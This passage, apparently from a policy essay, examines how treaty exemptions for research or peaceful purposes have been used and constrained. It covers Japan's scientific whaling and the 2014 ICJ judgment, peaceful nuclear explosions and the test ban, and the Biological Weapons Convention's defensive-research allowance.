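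The committee was often split, and its reports set out both views. In 2005, 63 of its members refused to review JARPA II because Japan had proposed to double the catch before anyone had properly assessed the results of the first programme. Japan went ahead on schedule. A government has little reason to improve its plans when the review comes too early to use the last programme's results and cannot stop the next programme.

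Japan had real scientific arguments. Antarctic minkes numbered in the hundreds of thousands, so a catch of a few hundred was unlikely to endanger them. A dead whale also yields data that a live one does not. Its earwax builds up in layers that reveal its age, its ovaries show signs of past pregnancies, and its stomach holds its recent meals. Japanese scientists wanted these data to estimate how many whales die naturally at each age, and how much fish and krill whales eat from stocks that people and other animals also use. They argued that the commission needed these estimates to manage whaling sensibly once the moratorium ended.

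Critics replied that the commission did not need it. By the mid-1990s the Scientific Committee had developed the Revised Management Procedure, a formula that sets safe catch limits from past catches and estimates of abundance from sighting surveys. A committee review in 1997 concluded that managing whales under the formula did not require JARPA's results, though they might improve it. JARPA also made poor progress toward its own goals. After catching 6,816 whales over 18 seasons, its estimate of the natural death rate was so imprecise that it could not exclude zero. Critics added that small skin samples taken with darts, faeces and satellite tags could answer many of the other questions.

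Japan's conduct since it gave up research permits partly supports both sides. It still surveys whales in the Antarctic but no longer kills them there. On a recent cruise, Institute of Cetacean Research scientists searched 3,156 nautical miles and counted 97 Antarctic minkes, 456 fin whales and 1,234 humpbacks. The formula uses this kind of information, and Japan could have gathered it all along without killing whales. But a sighting survey cannot show a whale's age or how often it has been pregnant, so Japan was right that some data required carcasses, and the dispute was over whether those data justified killing thousands of whales.

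Japan now gets data on whales from its commercial hunt. Its researchers examined all 238 sei, Bryde's and fin whales in its 2025 catch for 27 items, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan. A whale killed under a scientific or commercial permit can provide both meat and data.

### How anyone checked the catch

The convention leaves inspection and prosecution to each government, so the inspectors on Soviet whaling ships were Soviet officials. From the late 1940s into the 1970s, Soviet fleets killed roughly 180,000 more whales than they reported. In the Southern Hemisphere, they reported about 2,700 humpbacks but killed more than 48,000. The true figures stayed secret until 1993, when the biologist Alexey Yablokov and former colleagues from the whaling fleets began to publish them. Meanwhile, the Scientific Committee had been using false data to advise on quotas. The cheating fell sharply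 after 1972, when whaling countries began to exchange observers.

Research whaling had little of this problem. Japan had no need to hide kills that its own permits made legal. It announced in advance how many whales it planned to kill and reported its catches, including whales killed but not landed. The commission could count the whales quite well, but the count did not help it decide whether killing them was research.

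Legal whale meat on sale could hide illegal meat, and geneticists found a way to test for it. In 1993 the American researchers Scott Baker and Stephen Palumbi bought whale products in Japanese shops. Trade rules stopped them from taking the meat abroad, so they copied its DNA in a hotel room and took the copies home. Most of the meat was minke, but some was fin whale and humpback. The fin whale could have come from Iceland's permit hunt through legal imports. The humpback was harder to explain, because the commission had protected the species since the 1960s.

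Baker and colleagues later used DNA to tell individual whales apart in South Korean markets. They estimated that meat from 827 minkes had been on sale between 1999 and 2003, while official records listed 458 that had drowned in fishing nets, the only legal source of the meat. Japan and Norway have since set up DNA registers of legally hunted whales, so inspectors can check samples from shops against them. The Japanese government still pays for checks on illegal whale meat, according to *捕鯨対策*, the Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries' whaling budget request for fiscal 2027.

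### Catches before and after the moratorium

The table totals the commission's records by legal basis and shows that whaling shrank and then partly recovered. Each year includes the Antarctic season that began that year. The figures exclude illegal and accidental catches and subsistence hunts by indigenous and other local communities.

| Year | Research permits | Objection or reservation | Outside the commission | Total |
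|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 185 | 6,176 | 0 | 6,361 |
| 1988 | 348 | 0 | 0 | 348 |
| 1991 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 288 |
| 2005 | 1,282 | 639 | 0 | 1,921 |
| 2018 | 640 | 606 | 0 | 1,246 |
| 2022 | 0 | 729 | 270 | 999 |

Catches fell by about 95% in two years, so the moratorium did restrain whaling at first, but it did not cause the whole decline. The Soviet Union had a valid objection and could have continued commercial whaling, but it stopped in 1987 anyway, which alone reduced catches by about 3,000 whales a year. American pressure accounts for much of Japan's share of the decline.

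The total catch then rose almost sevenfold between 1991 and 2005, and whalers took two thirds of the 2005 catch under permits. Japan's catch rose from 241 whales in 1988 to 1,243 in 2005, which was 45% of what it had taken in its last commercial hunts. The Japanese government approved the increase by itself, over the objections of many of the commission's scientists. This is erosion by the test set out earlier, but only partial erosion, since even in the worst year whalers killed less than a third as many whales as in 1986.

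If the moratorium was meant to let depleted stocks recover, killing a few hundred Antarctic minke whales a year did little damage. Killing 1,628 sei whales in the North Pacific is harder to justify, because whalers had already badly depleted that species. For members who think killing whales is wrong in itself, every permit defeated the moratorium's purpose.

### Japan's departure

Japan gave notice on 26 December 2018 that it would leave the International Whaling Commission, and its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *捕鯨をめぐる情勢* (2025), an overview of whaling policy, gives Japan's reasons for leaving. Most members opposed all whaling, including whaling for research. The review of the moratorium due by 1990 had not taken place and probably never would, because a three-quarters majority was needed. Japan had negotiated for more than 30 years, and at the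 commission's meeting in September 2018 members rejected the idea that supporters and opponents of whaling could coexist.

The complaint about the review is partly fair. The Scientific Committee did assess several stocks and produced its formula, which the commission accepted in 1994. But the commission never used it to set a commercial limit, because members could not agree on inspection rules and many did not want whaling to resume at all. The moratorium, which its supporters had justified by scientific uncertainty, therefore stayed in place after scientists had worked out how to deal with that uncertainty.

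Defenders of Article VIII often say that it kept Japan inside the agreement, where other members could at least watch and argue with it. The timing gives this some support. Japan gave up its objection knowing it could keep a fleet at sea under permits, and it stayed for three decades while hunting under them. Iceland left within three years of ending its permit hunt. But Japan had other reasons to stay, including its relations with the United States. The law of the sea also requires states to work through international organisations to conserve whales, and Japan would have found an Antarctic hunt much harder to defend outside the commission.

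The exemption did not keep Japan in the International Whaling Commission permanently. When Japan left, it could still issue permits under Article VIII and had permit programmes running in the Southern Ocean and the North Pacific. But it wanted to hunt whales commercially and openly, which the exemption did not allow.

Japan killed fewer whales after leaving the International Whaling Commission. It took 640 under permits in 2018 and 307 commercially in 2020. The drop came entirely from the end of its Antarctic hunt. In the North Pacific, the catch went from 306 under research permits to 307 under commercial quotas.

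However, the mix of species caught changed between 2018 and 2020. The catch of sei whales fell from 135 to 25 and that of minke whales from 171 to 95, while the catch of Bryde's whales rose from none to 187. The Fisheries Agency reports that Japan now hunts only in its own waters, within limits calculated by the commission's formula. The smaller hunting area explains part of the fall in sei whales, but the commercial hunt, with its calculated limit, still killed fewer whales of the depleted species than the research hunt, whose limit the government set itself.

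Catches have stayed in this range since. Japan took 294 whales in the year before it added fin whales to the hunt, according to ThePrint. In 2025 it took 60 fin, 35 sei and 143 Bryde's whales, as well as minkes from coastal stations. The Fisheries Agency announced 2026 limits of 145 minkes and 153 Bryde's whales, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan lists yearly limits of 60 fin and 56 sei whales. Each limit is less than 1% of the ministry's estimate of the stock. The factory ship took 70 whales on its last voyage before August 2026, according to *世界唯一の捕鯨母船「関鯨丸」博多港初入港* (2026), a report by the Japanese broadcaster KBC.

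Since leaving the International Whaling Commission, Japan no longer has a vote there or a duty under the convention to keep within any catch limit, and it could raise its quotas without anyone else's approval. It still sends catch data to the commission and works with the commission's scientists, so other countries have kept some of the oversight that the exemption was supposed to preserve.

Hovden argues that the commission should allow commercial whaling on abundant stocks under strict rules, so that whaling countries remain members and the industry can shrink as demand falls. Recent catches make such a decline plausible. Norwegian whalers killed 418 minkes in 2026 out of a quota of 1,641 (Ekolist.cz, *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků malých*, 2026). Iceland's only active whaling company took 93 fin whales in a season that bad weather interrupted for about 25 days (Iceland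 Review, *Iceland's Whaling Season Ends After 93 Fin Whales*, 2026), and it faces a renewed push for a national ban (Gronholt-Pedersen, *Iceland's Last Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban*, 2026). Demand is weak in Japan too, but the government plans to spend about ¥5.1 billion to support whaling in fiscal 2027, which could keep the fleet at sea long after customers lose interest.

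## The court test for whether whaling was scientific research

Article VIII let the government that wanted to kill whales decide whether the killing was research. A court reviewed such a decision for the first time in *Australia v. Japan*. The International Court of Justice's judgment of 31 March 2014, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), sets out a test for whether killing whales is "for purposes of scientific research". The court can settle disputes only between states that have accepted its authority.

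### The claims, the vote and the order

Australia sued on 31 May 2010 over JARPA II, Japan's second Antarctic programme. It called the programme commercial whaling in disguise and said Japan had broken three rules in the convention's Schedule: the zero catch limit, a ban on factory ships processing any whales except minkes, and a ban on commercial whaling in the Southern Ocean Sanctuary. It also accused Japan of not submitting its permits properly for scientific review. New Zealand intervened to argue for a narrow reading of Article VIII. Japan replied that the whaling was research and therefore exempt, and that the court had no jurisdiction.

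The judges unanimously found that they had jurisdiction. They ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the JARPA II permits fell outside Article VIII and that Japan had therefore broken all three rules. They cleared Japan of the procedural charge by 13 votes to 3, because it had sent its research plan to the Scientific Committee before issuing the first permit.

The court ordered Japan to revoke its JARPA II permits and issue no more under that programme. Australia had also asked for an order barring any future permit that was not for research. The court saw no need for this because every member of the whaling convention already had a duty not to issue such permits, but it said it expected Japan to take account of its reasoning. The order did not cover Japan's hunt in the North Pacific, which continued under research permits until 2019.

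### Comparing the methods with the stated aims

The court first asks whether the programme involves scientific research. It then compares the killing with the programme's stated aims, and asks whether those aims give reasonable grounds for the way the government planned the programme and carried it out.

On the first step, Australia wanted the court to define science. Its expert Marc Mangel, a mathematical biologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, proposed four criteria: defined and achievable aims, appropriate methods, peer review, and no harm to the whale stock. The judges thought these criteria described good research rather than what the treaty meant by research, and they offered no definition of their own. JARPA II passed this step because its staff systematically collected and analysed data.

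At the second step, the research aims alone must account for the number of whales killed, whatever other motives officials have. Australia had evidence of such motives. In 1983 a Japanese official had said the government's goal was to make sure that whaling could continue "in some form or another", and in 2012 the head of the Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary committee that the Antarctic programme was necessary for a stable supply of minke meat. The court answered that governments often have several goals, and that an official's other motives neither disqualify a programme nor justify it. A government may sell the meat to pay for research, but it may not raise money by killing more whales than the research reasonably needs.

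The judges also expected Japan to explain the basis for the permits it had issued. Japan first argued that the court could check only for bad faith or for decisions that were arbitrary or manifestly unreasonable. Near the end of the hearings, it agreed that the question was whether its decision was "objectively reasonable".

Australia did not have to prove that JARPA II was commercial. The court read the Schedule as covering all whaling except research and aboriginal subsistence hunting, so a programme that failed the test came under the zero limit.

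### Killing whales and the alternatives

The court listed seven things it might examine: the decision to use lethal methods, the scale of the killing, how the planners chose sample sizes, the gap between planned and actual catches, the time frame, the scientific output, and coordination with related research.

Japan did well on the first part of the test. Both sides agreed that nobody can examine a whale's internal organs or stomach contents without killing it, and the judges left it to scientists to debate the value of those data. The judges also rejected Australia's claim that Article VIII allows killing only when no other method will work. The commission's resolutions asked members to consider non-lethal methods but did not require them to use those methods wherever they could.

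However, Japan had accepted a duty to give such resolutions due regard, and it could not show that it had done so. When a judge asked what analysis it had made of non-lethal methods before setting its sample sizes, Japan pointed to two documents. One was a one-page summary from 1997 of a disagreement within the Scientific Committee. The other was an unpublished paper on the earlier programme, written in 2007, two years after JARPA II began. That paper called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of research. The court found no sign that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales and collect more data by other means.

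### How Japan arrived at 850 minke whales

JARPA II raised the yearly target for minke whales from 400 to 850. Japan explained the increase by the programme's new aims of monitoring the Antarctic ecosystem and modelling how whale species compete for food. But it told the court that what it measured and how it measured it were "basically the same" as before.

Japan's scientists listed what they wanted to measure and used a standard formula to work out how many whales each measurement required. Australia accepted the formula but disputed the numbers that went into it. The court used the pregnancy rate among mature female minkes as its example. The researchers assumed that 90% were pregnant at the start and calculated the yearly catch needed to detect a decline.

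| Yearly decline to detect | Whales per year in a six-year study | Whales per year in a twelve-year study |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |
| 3% | 138 | 18 |

The length of the study matters so much because a steady trend adds up to a larger change over a longer period. If researchers sample *n* whales a year for *T* years, the variance of the estimated trend is roughly proportional to 1/(*nT*³). Doubling the length therefore cuts the yearly catch needed for the same precision to about an eighth. To detect a 1.5% decline, the six-year study would kill 3,978 whales in total and the twelve-year study would kill 1,044.

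Japan chose six years and a decline of 1% to 1.5%, which gave a range of 663 to 1,617 whales a year. It made similar calculations for the age at which minkes mature, blubber thickness, contaminant levels, stock mixing, and population trends. Most of the results fell between 800 and 1,000, so Japan settled on 850.

The judges could not tell why Japan had chosen six years and about 850 whales, though they did not say that either number was wrong. The research plan gave little reason for the size of the change it aimed to detect, except for the age at maturity. For the other five measurements, it did not explain why detecting a larger change, which would require a smaller catch, would not be enough, yet its choices kept leading to a catch of about 850.

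Japan's reasons for the six-year period also changed. In writing, it said it needed three data points from each area, and the fleet visited each area every other year. At the hearings it said the period matched the programme's six-year review, then withdrew this and cited the review period for the commission's catch formula instead. Lars Walløe, Japan's expert, called the period "arbitrary". He thought a sample of 850 whales was about right, but had the impression that funding had influenced the sample sizes, which did not bother him. Mangel testified that a smaller catch could give nearly the same accuracy, and Japan did not refute him.

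Australia argued that Japan had worked backwards from the number of whales it wanted. The court said the missing explanations lent support to this argument, but it did not find the argument proved.

The evidence on larger whales was more damaging because it came from Japan's own calculations. Japan planned to kill 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year, but had calculated that it needed at least 131 of each to detect the change it was looking for in the age at maturity. Walløe added that most fin whales live north of the research area and that the ships could take only the smaller ones, which ruled out a random sample. Japan also planned to study these two species over twelve years, so a review after six could reveal little about competition between species. If the programme could not produce its model of competition, the model was a poor reason for doubling the minke catch.

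### Actual catches, time frame and results

Japan blamed the fire on its factory ship and sabotage by activists for its catching fewer minke whales than planned. The court accepted that sabotage could have contributed, but noted that catches had already fallen to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the sabotage incidents Japan cited. Japan never revised its aims or targets to reflect the smaller catches, and its permits still authorised humpback catches, which it had suspended for political reasons.

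Japan argued that the smaller catches would still produce useful results if it ran the research for longer or accepted less accuracy. This implied that it had never needed its target of 850 whales a year. Japan also said its ecosystem model could use data on fin whales and humpbacks collected by non-lethal methods, which weakened its case for killing them.

JARPA II had no end date, and the judges thought a time frame with intermediate targets would have been more appropriate. By the time of the hearings, whalers had killed about 3,600 minke whales for the programme, but Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers. One used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither addressed the programme's stated aims. Japan's evidence of cooperation with other Japanese institutes concerned the earlier programme. Walløe said that working with foreign teams would be difficult because scientists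 disagree so strongly about killing whales. The short publication record and limited cooperation are weaker evidence than the sample sizes, since major results might reasonably have come later and a controversial programme may struggle to find partners however good its science.

### The four dissents

The four dissenting judges came from Japan, France, Morocco and Somalia. Owada (2014), the Japanese judge, argued in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada* that the treaty gives the government that issues the permit the power to design the research. In 1946 a delegate proposed making governments consult the commission before issuing permits, but the conference did not adopt the idea. Owada would have presumed good faith and required Australia to prove that the programme was unreasonable.

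Owada traced the word "reasonable" to a trade dispute over hormones at the World Trade Organization. The appeal body in that case asked only whether a government's risk assessment rested on coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence, even if most scientists disagreed with it. In his view, the majority had gone much further and made its own scientific assessment, which judges are not qualified to do. This is a fair criticism of some passages in the judgment, such as those on scientific output. But Japan's samples were too small by its own calculations, so they would have trouble passing even the test Owada preferred.

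The burden of proof matters a great deal when one side holds the information. If Australia had to show that there was no good reason for a sample of 850 whales, a government could protect a programme by explaining as little as possible. Even so, *Owada and the whale* (2015), a post on the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog, suggests that the dissent helps explain why the ruling may not have convinced the Japanese authorities.

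Bennouna (2014), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Bennouna*, objected that a series of doubts does not add up to proof of a breach. He thought the majority's reasoning about the shortfall in catches oddly implied that Japan would have looked more scientific if it had killed every whale in its plan. He also compared the catch of about 3,300 minkes with a population of between 338,000 and 1,486,000. That would be a good answer to a charge of depleting the stock, but Australia did not make that charge. As for the shortfall, the majority objected mainly to Japan's failure to adjust its plan in response.

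In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Yusuf* (2014), Yusuf complained that the court had found breaches of rules on commercial whaling without deciding that the whaling was commercial. Bennouna (2014) made the same complaint. Yusuf also found it paradoxical to call a programme scientific research and then deny that it was for purposes of research. Both can be true, because a team may do real research on every whale it kills and still kill several times as many as its questions require, in which case research does not explain the extra deaths. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Abraham* (2014), Abraham thought that the words "for purposes of" required the court to look at the aims Japan was actually pursuing. He saw no manifest mismatch between the stated aims and the methods, and thought the majority had presumed the worst of Japan.

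Owada, Bennouna and Yusuf all wanted to leave the scientific review to the commission's own bodies. Such a review was already under way. According to the *Report of the Expert Workshop to Review the Japanese JARPA II* (2015), the reviewers had met in Tokyo from 24 to 28 February 2014, about a month before the judgment. The judges might have learned something by waiting for the reviewers' report, but the review was advisory and could not have stopped the hunt.

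### The new programme, NEWREP-A

Japan called off its next Antarctic hunt. Two of its ships instead spent 32 days counting whales there, as Matsuoka, Tsunekawa and colleagues describe in *Cruise report of the 2014/15 Japanese dedicated whale sighting survey*. On 18 November 2014, Japan submitted a new plan, known as NEWREP-A, which its government later revised as *Research Plan for New Scientific Whale Research Program*.

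The new plan answered many of the court's criticisms. Japan would kill only minkes, up to 333 a year for twelve years, or 3,996 in all. An appendix calculated a sample size based on how well it could detect changes in the age at maturity, the only measurement for which the court had found much explanation in the old plan. Japan also promised somewhat more non-lethal work, according to ENN's *Japan's 'scientific whaling' fail*.

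An expert panel set up by the commission reviewed the proposal in February 2015 but "was not able to determine whether lethal sampling is necessary" for the plan's two main aims, as quoted in SeafoodNews' *Japan's New Whaling Plan Rejected by IWC Experts*. The New Zealand broadcaster RNZ (2015) reported that the panel wanted Japan to spend another two to three years gathering the information. Japan instead did some extra analysis within a few months and took it to the Scientific Committee. According to Japan's own account, the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Result of the International Whaling Commission’s Scientific Committee (SC) review* (2015), the committee agreed that there had been "substantial progress" on several of the panel's recommendations.

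The fleet sailed again in late 2015 and over four seasons killed almost exactly the planned number of minkes, closing the gap between plan and catch that had hurt Japan's case in court. The new target was 61% below the old one, but the yearly catch was more than three times that of the 2012/13 season.

In October 2015, before the fleet left, Japan also changed the terms on which it accepts the court's jurisdiction. Its 2007 declaration, which Australia had relied on, covered nearly all legal disputes. The new one excludes disputes about research on living marine resources and about their conservation, management or exploitation. Australia therefore could not challenge NEWREP-A on the same basis, and no court ruled on the programme before it ended in 2019.

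### What an outside test can and cannot do

It is hard to say whether NEWREP-A would have passed the court's test. The International Fund for Animal Welfare, a campaign group, went too far when it argued in a statement on Scoop, *Independent experts slam Japan’s new whaling plan*, that the expert panel's findings made the plan illegal under the court's criteria. The court had not required Japan to prove that killing was the only possible method, and it had declined to judge whether a programme's aims were worth pursuing. A government can therefore choose aims that require killing many whales, and if its calculations are sound and it documents its reasons, the test gives a court little ground to object.

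The test is better at catching a programme whose size its own aims cannot explain, and it doesn't require proof of officials' private motives. The law article *ICJ Halts Antarctic Whaling* stresses that the exemption is no longer "self-judging". This change came very late for Japan's Antarctic hunt. By then, whalers had killed about 10,700 minkes there under research permits since 1987, and Japan had issued new permits every season in the nearly four years since Australia filed its case.

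A reviewer with the power to refuse permits could have applied much of this test in 1987, before any whales were killed under those permits. Actual catches, published results and working partnerships take years to judge, but a reviewer can examine the case for lethal methods, the alternatives, the scale of the killing, the sample sizes and the time frame in a research plan. A regulator could ask similar questions about an AI project that claims to be safety research.

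## Peaceful and defensive exceptions in nuclear and biological treaties

The International Court of Justice could judge Japan's whaling by comparing the number of whales killed with the number the research needed. Such a comparison is less useful when a single permitted act can do what the treaty exists to prevent. A government that sets off one nuclear device to dig a canal also learns that its bomb design works, and a laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine has anthrax that could be used in a weapon. Negotiators eventually refused to exempt peaceful nuclear explosions from the nuclear test ban, but the treaty against biological weapons still allows defensive work.

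### Nuclear explosions for digging and drilling

From the late 1950s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosives for large construction and mining projects. In the American Sedan test of 1962, a 104-kiloton device, about seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, blew a crater about 390 metres wide in the Nevada desert. American engineers also used nuclear explosions to free natural gas from rock, but the gas was slightly radioactive and nobody wanted to buy it. The Soviet Union set off more than 120 civilian nuclear explosions between 1965 and 1988 to put out burning gas wells, hollow out underground stores and map deep layers of rock.

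The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 dates from this hopeful period. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive device. In return, Article V promised them the benefits of peaceful explosions, under international observation and at the lowest possible charge. A country without nuclear weapons could ask a nuclear power to dig a harbour for it with a nuclear explosion, but could not build the device itself. The arrangement carefully separated the benefits of nuclear explosives from the dangerous knowledge of how to make them, but no country ever used it.

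India did not join the treaty. According to a United Nations history of nuclear testing, it exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974 and announced that the explosion was "for peaceful purposes". The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied on the understanding that India would use it peacefully. India argued that it had kept to that understanding. Canada, which had warned beforehand that it would not accept this interpretation, cut off nuclear cooperation.

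India never used a nuclear device for an engineering project. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had helped lead the work, said publicly that the 1974 device had been a bomb. A year later India tested five more and declared itself a nuclear power. India may have been partly sincere in calling the 1974 test peaceful, since it waited 24 years before testing again and its leaders may have been undecided about building an arsenal. But its engineers learned the same things from the explosion whatever the leaders intended.

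### How the 1976 treaty avoided judging purpose

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. If peaceful explosions had no limit, either side could have tested a larger weapon and claimed the explosion was for a civilian project, such as digging a canal. They spent the next 18 months negotiating a second treaty to prevent this. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* acknowledges that there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of peaceful nuclear devices and that of weapons.

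The negotiators therefore based the rules on an explosion's location and size. Any underground nuclear explosion away from the declared weapons test sites counted as peaceful, whatever its purpose, and had to stay within 150 kilotons. Weapons tests had the same limit, so neither side could justify a larger explosion by calling it peaceful. Engineers had to develop new explosive devices at a weapons test site, even if they meant to use them for digging.

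The two governments completed the protocol, which contains detailed checks, in 1990. A country planning an explosion above 35 kilotons had to give 180 days' notice before lowering the device into the ground. The other country could then send inspectors or measure the explosion's size from the shock wave in nearby rock. Such explosions needed special arrangements if the cavity was larger than 20,000 cubic metres, because a large cavity muffles the vibrations that distant instruments pick up.

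The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990, after both countries had stopped peaceful explosions, so nobody tried these checks on a real project. The treaty's design also depended on weapons tests being legal up to the same size. Under a complete ban on weapons tests, any permitted peaceful explosion would have been a valuable loophole.

### Why the 1996 test ban has no peaceful exemption

Negotiators in Geneva faced that problem when they drafted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996. China wanted the treaty to allow peaceful nuclear explosions. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not give up a potentially useful technology forever. Almost every other delegation opposed China's position, according to *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations published by the UN's disarmament research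 institute, UNIDIR. China proposed that only the nuclear-weapon states could carry out peaceful explosions, under strict monitoring. India then proposed including any country that had already conducted one, which would have added only India and embarrassed China.

In February 1996 Iran offered a compromise that would let a country carry out a peaceful explosion in exceptional circumstances if four fifths of the treaty's members approved its application. Several governments that disliked peaceful explosions were ready to accept this because they expected no application to succeed.

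Campaigners persuaded many of them that the application process was itself dangerous. To show that an explosion would bring no military benefit, a country would need scientists to design and study suitable devices. Weapons laboratories could have used this to justify continuing their research for decades without setting off an explosion. An exemption can therefore weaken a ban even if nobody is expected to use it, because it gives people a legitimate reason to prepare.

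China and Canada worked out the final text in June. Article I forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Article VIII lets a member ask a review conference to consider allowing peaceful explosions, but that conference and then a separate amendment conference must each agree by consensus, so one country could block the change at either stage. China could tell its public that peaceful explosions might still be allowed one day, and the other countries got a treaty that banned them.

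The negotiators also refused an exemption for safety tests. Britain and France had wanted to keep testing the safety of their existing weapons, but dropped this demand in 1995, when they and the United States accepted a ban on explosions of any size, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. By then, countries gave up little by banning peaceful explosions, because the American and Soviet programmes had produced few economic benefits. The ban on peaceful explosions is therefore weaker evidence for refusing an exemption when the permitted work is valuable.

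### Very small explosions and subcritical tests

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The usual definition comes from the negotiating record and depends on whether the experiment produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. When a plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. Let *k* be the average number of further splits that each split causes, and suppose a reaction starts with 1,000 splits. If *k* is 0.9, these cause 900 more, then 810, and the reaction dies out after about 10,000 splits in total. If *k* is 1.1, the number of splits per generation grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 generations, or about a millionth of a second.

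| Experiment | Chain reaction | Under the 1996 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical explosives alone | None | Allowed |
| Subcritical test, in which chemical explosives compress some plutonium | Dies out (*k* stays below 1) | Allowed |
| Hydronuclear test, which may release less nuclear energy than a few kilograms of TNT | Grows very briefly (*k* passes 1) | Forbidden |
| Full weapons test or peaceful explosion | Grows until the device blows apart | Forbidden |

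This rule applies regardless of a test's purpose, but it still allows weapons laboratories to do a lot of work. In November 1995, during the negotiations, the US Department of Energy announced a programme of subcritical tests using plutonium. Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka criticised it in Geneva. Atal Behari Vajpayee, soon to be India's prime minister, had already argued that improving warheads by new methods would go against the spirit of a test ban. Iran's draft would have banned all nuclear weapons tests, including those without an explosion, but the majority chose to ban only explosions.

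The ban has been a serious restraint, though critics were right that it would not stop all weapons development. Countries carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and May 1998, according to the UN history. Since the treaty opened for signature in September 1996, the only declared tests have been five by India, six by Pakistan and six by North Korea, and none of the three had signed it.

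### The test ban in 2026

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine are missing, including the United States, China and Russia. Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The great powers observe testing moratoria that they declared themselves. The preparatory body in Vienna already runs most of the monitoring network, with 307 of 337 planned facilities certified, according to the CTBTO (2026). The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

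The network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and it detected all six North Korean tests. A hydronuclear test could be thousands of times smaller than this threshold. The treaty allows short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, but only once it is in force.

On 6 February 2026 the American official Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large cavity (decoupling), as the 1976 treaty's negotiators had feared. China called the accusation "outright lies". *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) reports that the network recorded two very small tremors that day, 12 seconds apart and more than 100 kilometres from the edge of China's old test site. Both were far weaker than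 a 500-tonne explosion, and the CTBTO could not determine their cause. No independent body had confirmed the accusation by October, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

If the accusation is true, China secretly breached its own commitment rather than eroding it. Erosion would be more likely if governments privately disagreed about how small an explosion must be to fall outside a moratorium. The United States has repeatedly accused Russia of very low-yield tests, and Rusten recommends talks on how each country interprets its own moratorium.

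In October 2025, President Trump ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said within days that this did not mean explosions, but President Putin told his military to prepare options. Russia still promises to respond if America tests, and its foreign ministry repeated this in September 2026, according to the state broadcaster Vesti.

Even attempts to improve verification can look threatening, because a satellite photograph of tunnels and trucks cannot show whether the explosive underground is nuclear. The US nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA (2026), announced that it had set off chemical explosives under the Nevada desert on 30 September 2026 to learn how to detect small nuclear tests. Russia and others had questioned similar American experiments in 2023 and 2024.

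Better instruments at the sites could settle much of this dispute. A chain reaction gives off a burst of neutrons, so Rusten proposes placing standard neutron detectors beside any experiment with plutonium or enriched uranium, with help from independent scientists. In October the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised on-site inspections in Namibia in November. These measures are promising because the dispute is about a physical event, so nobody has to establish what the scientists were thinking.

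### What the biological weapons treaty permits

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Under Article I, members may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins unless "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" justify the types and quantities involved. The article also forbids weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to spread such agents or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

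"Prophylactic" covers medical work such as vaccines, and "protective" covers equipment such as masks, air filters and detectors. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon. Outsiders can check the "types" and "quantities" of germs it holds, but the convention names no forbidden germs and sets no maximum amounts. The list of forbidden acts also starts with development and leaves out research, although the two are hard to separate.

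The drafters had good reasons to avoid a list of banned agents. Biologists can alter organisms, so a list would soon have gaps, and nearly every dangerous germ also causes natural disease that doctors need to study. A weight limit also works badly for living things. With enough food and space, a milligram of bacteria that doubles every half hour becomes a kilogram after 20 doublings, or ten hours, so a government that had obeyed a strict limit for years could exceed it within a day.

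The convention did not create an inspection body. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto action. In 1972, those five included the countries with the most advanced germ weapons programmes.

### The hidden Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons work. In the mid-1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to develop vaccines and other civilian products. Biopreparat and the military's laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people and worked on weapons based on anthrax, plague, smallpox and Marburg virus.

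In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but some respected Western scientists found the official story plausible. In the early 1990s the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

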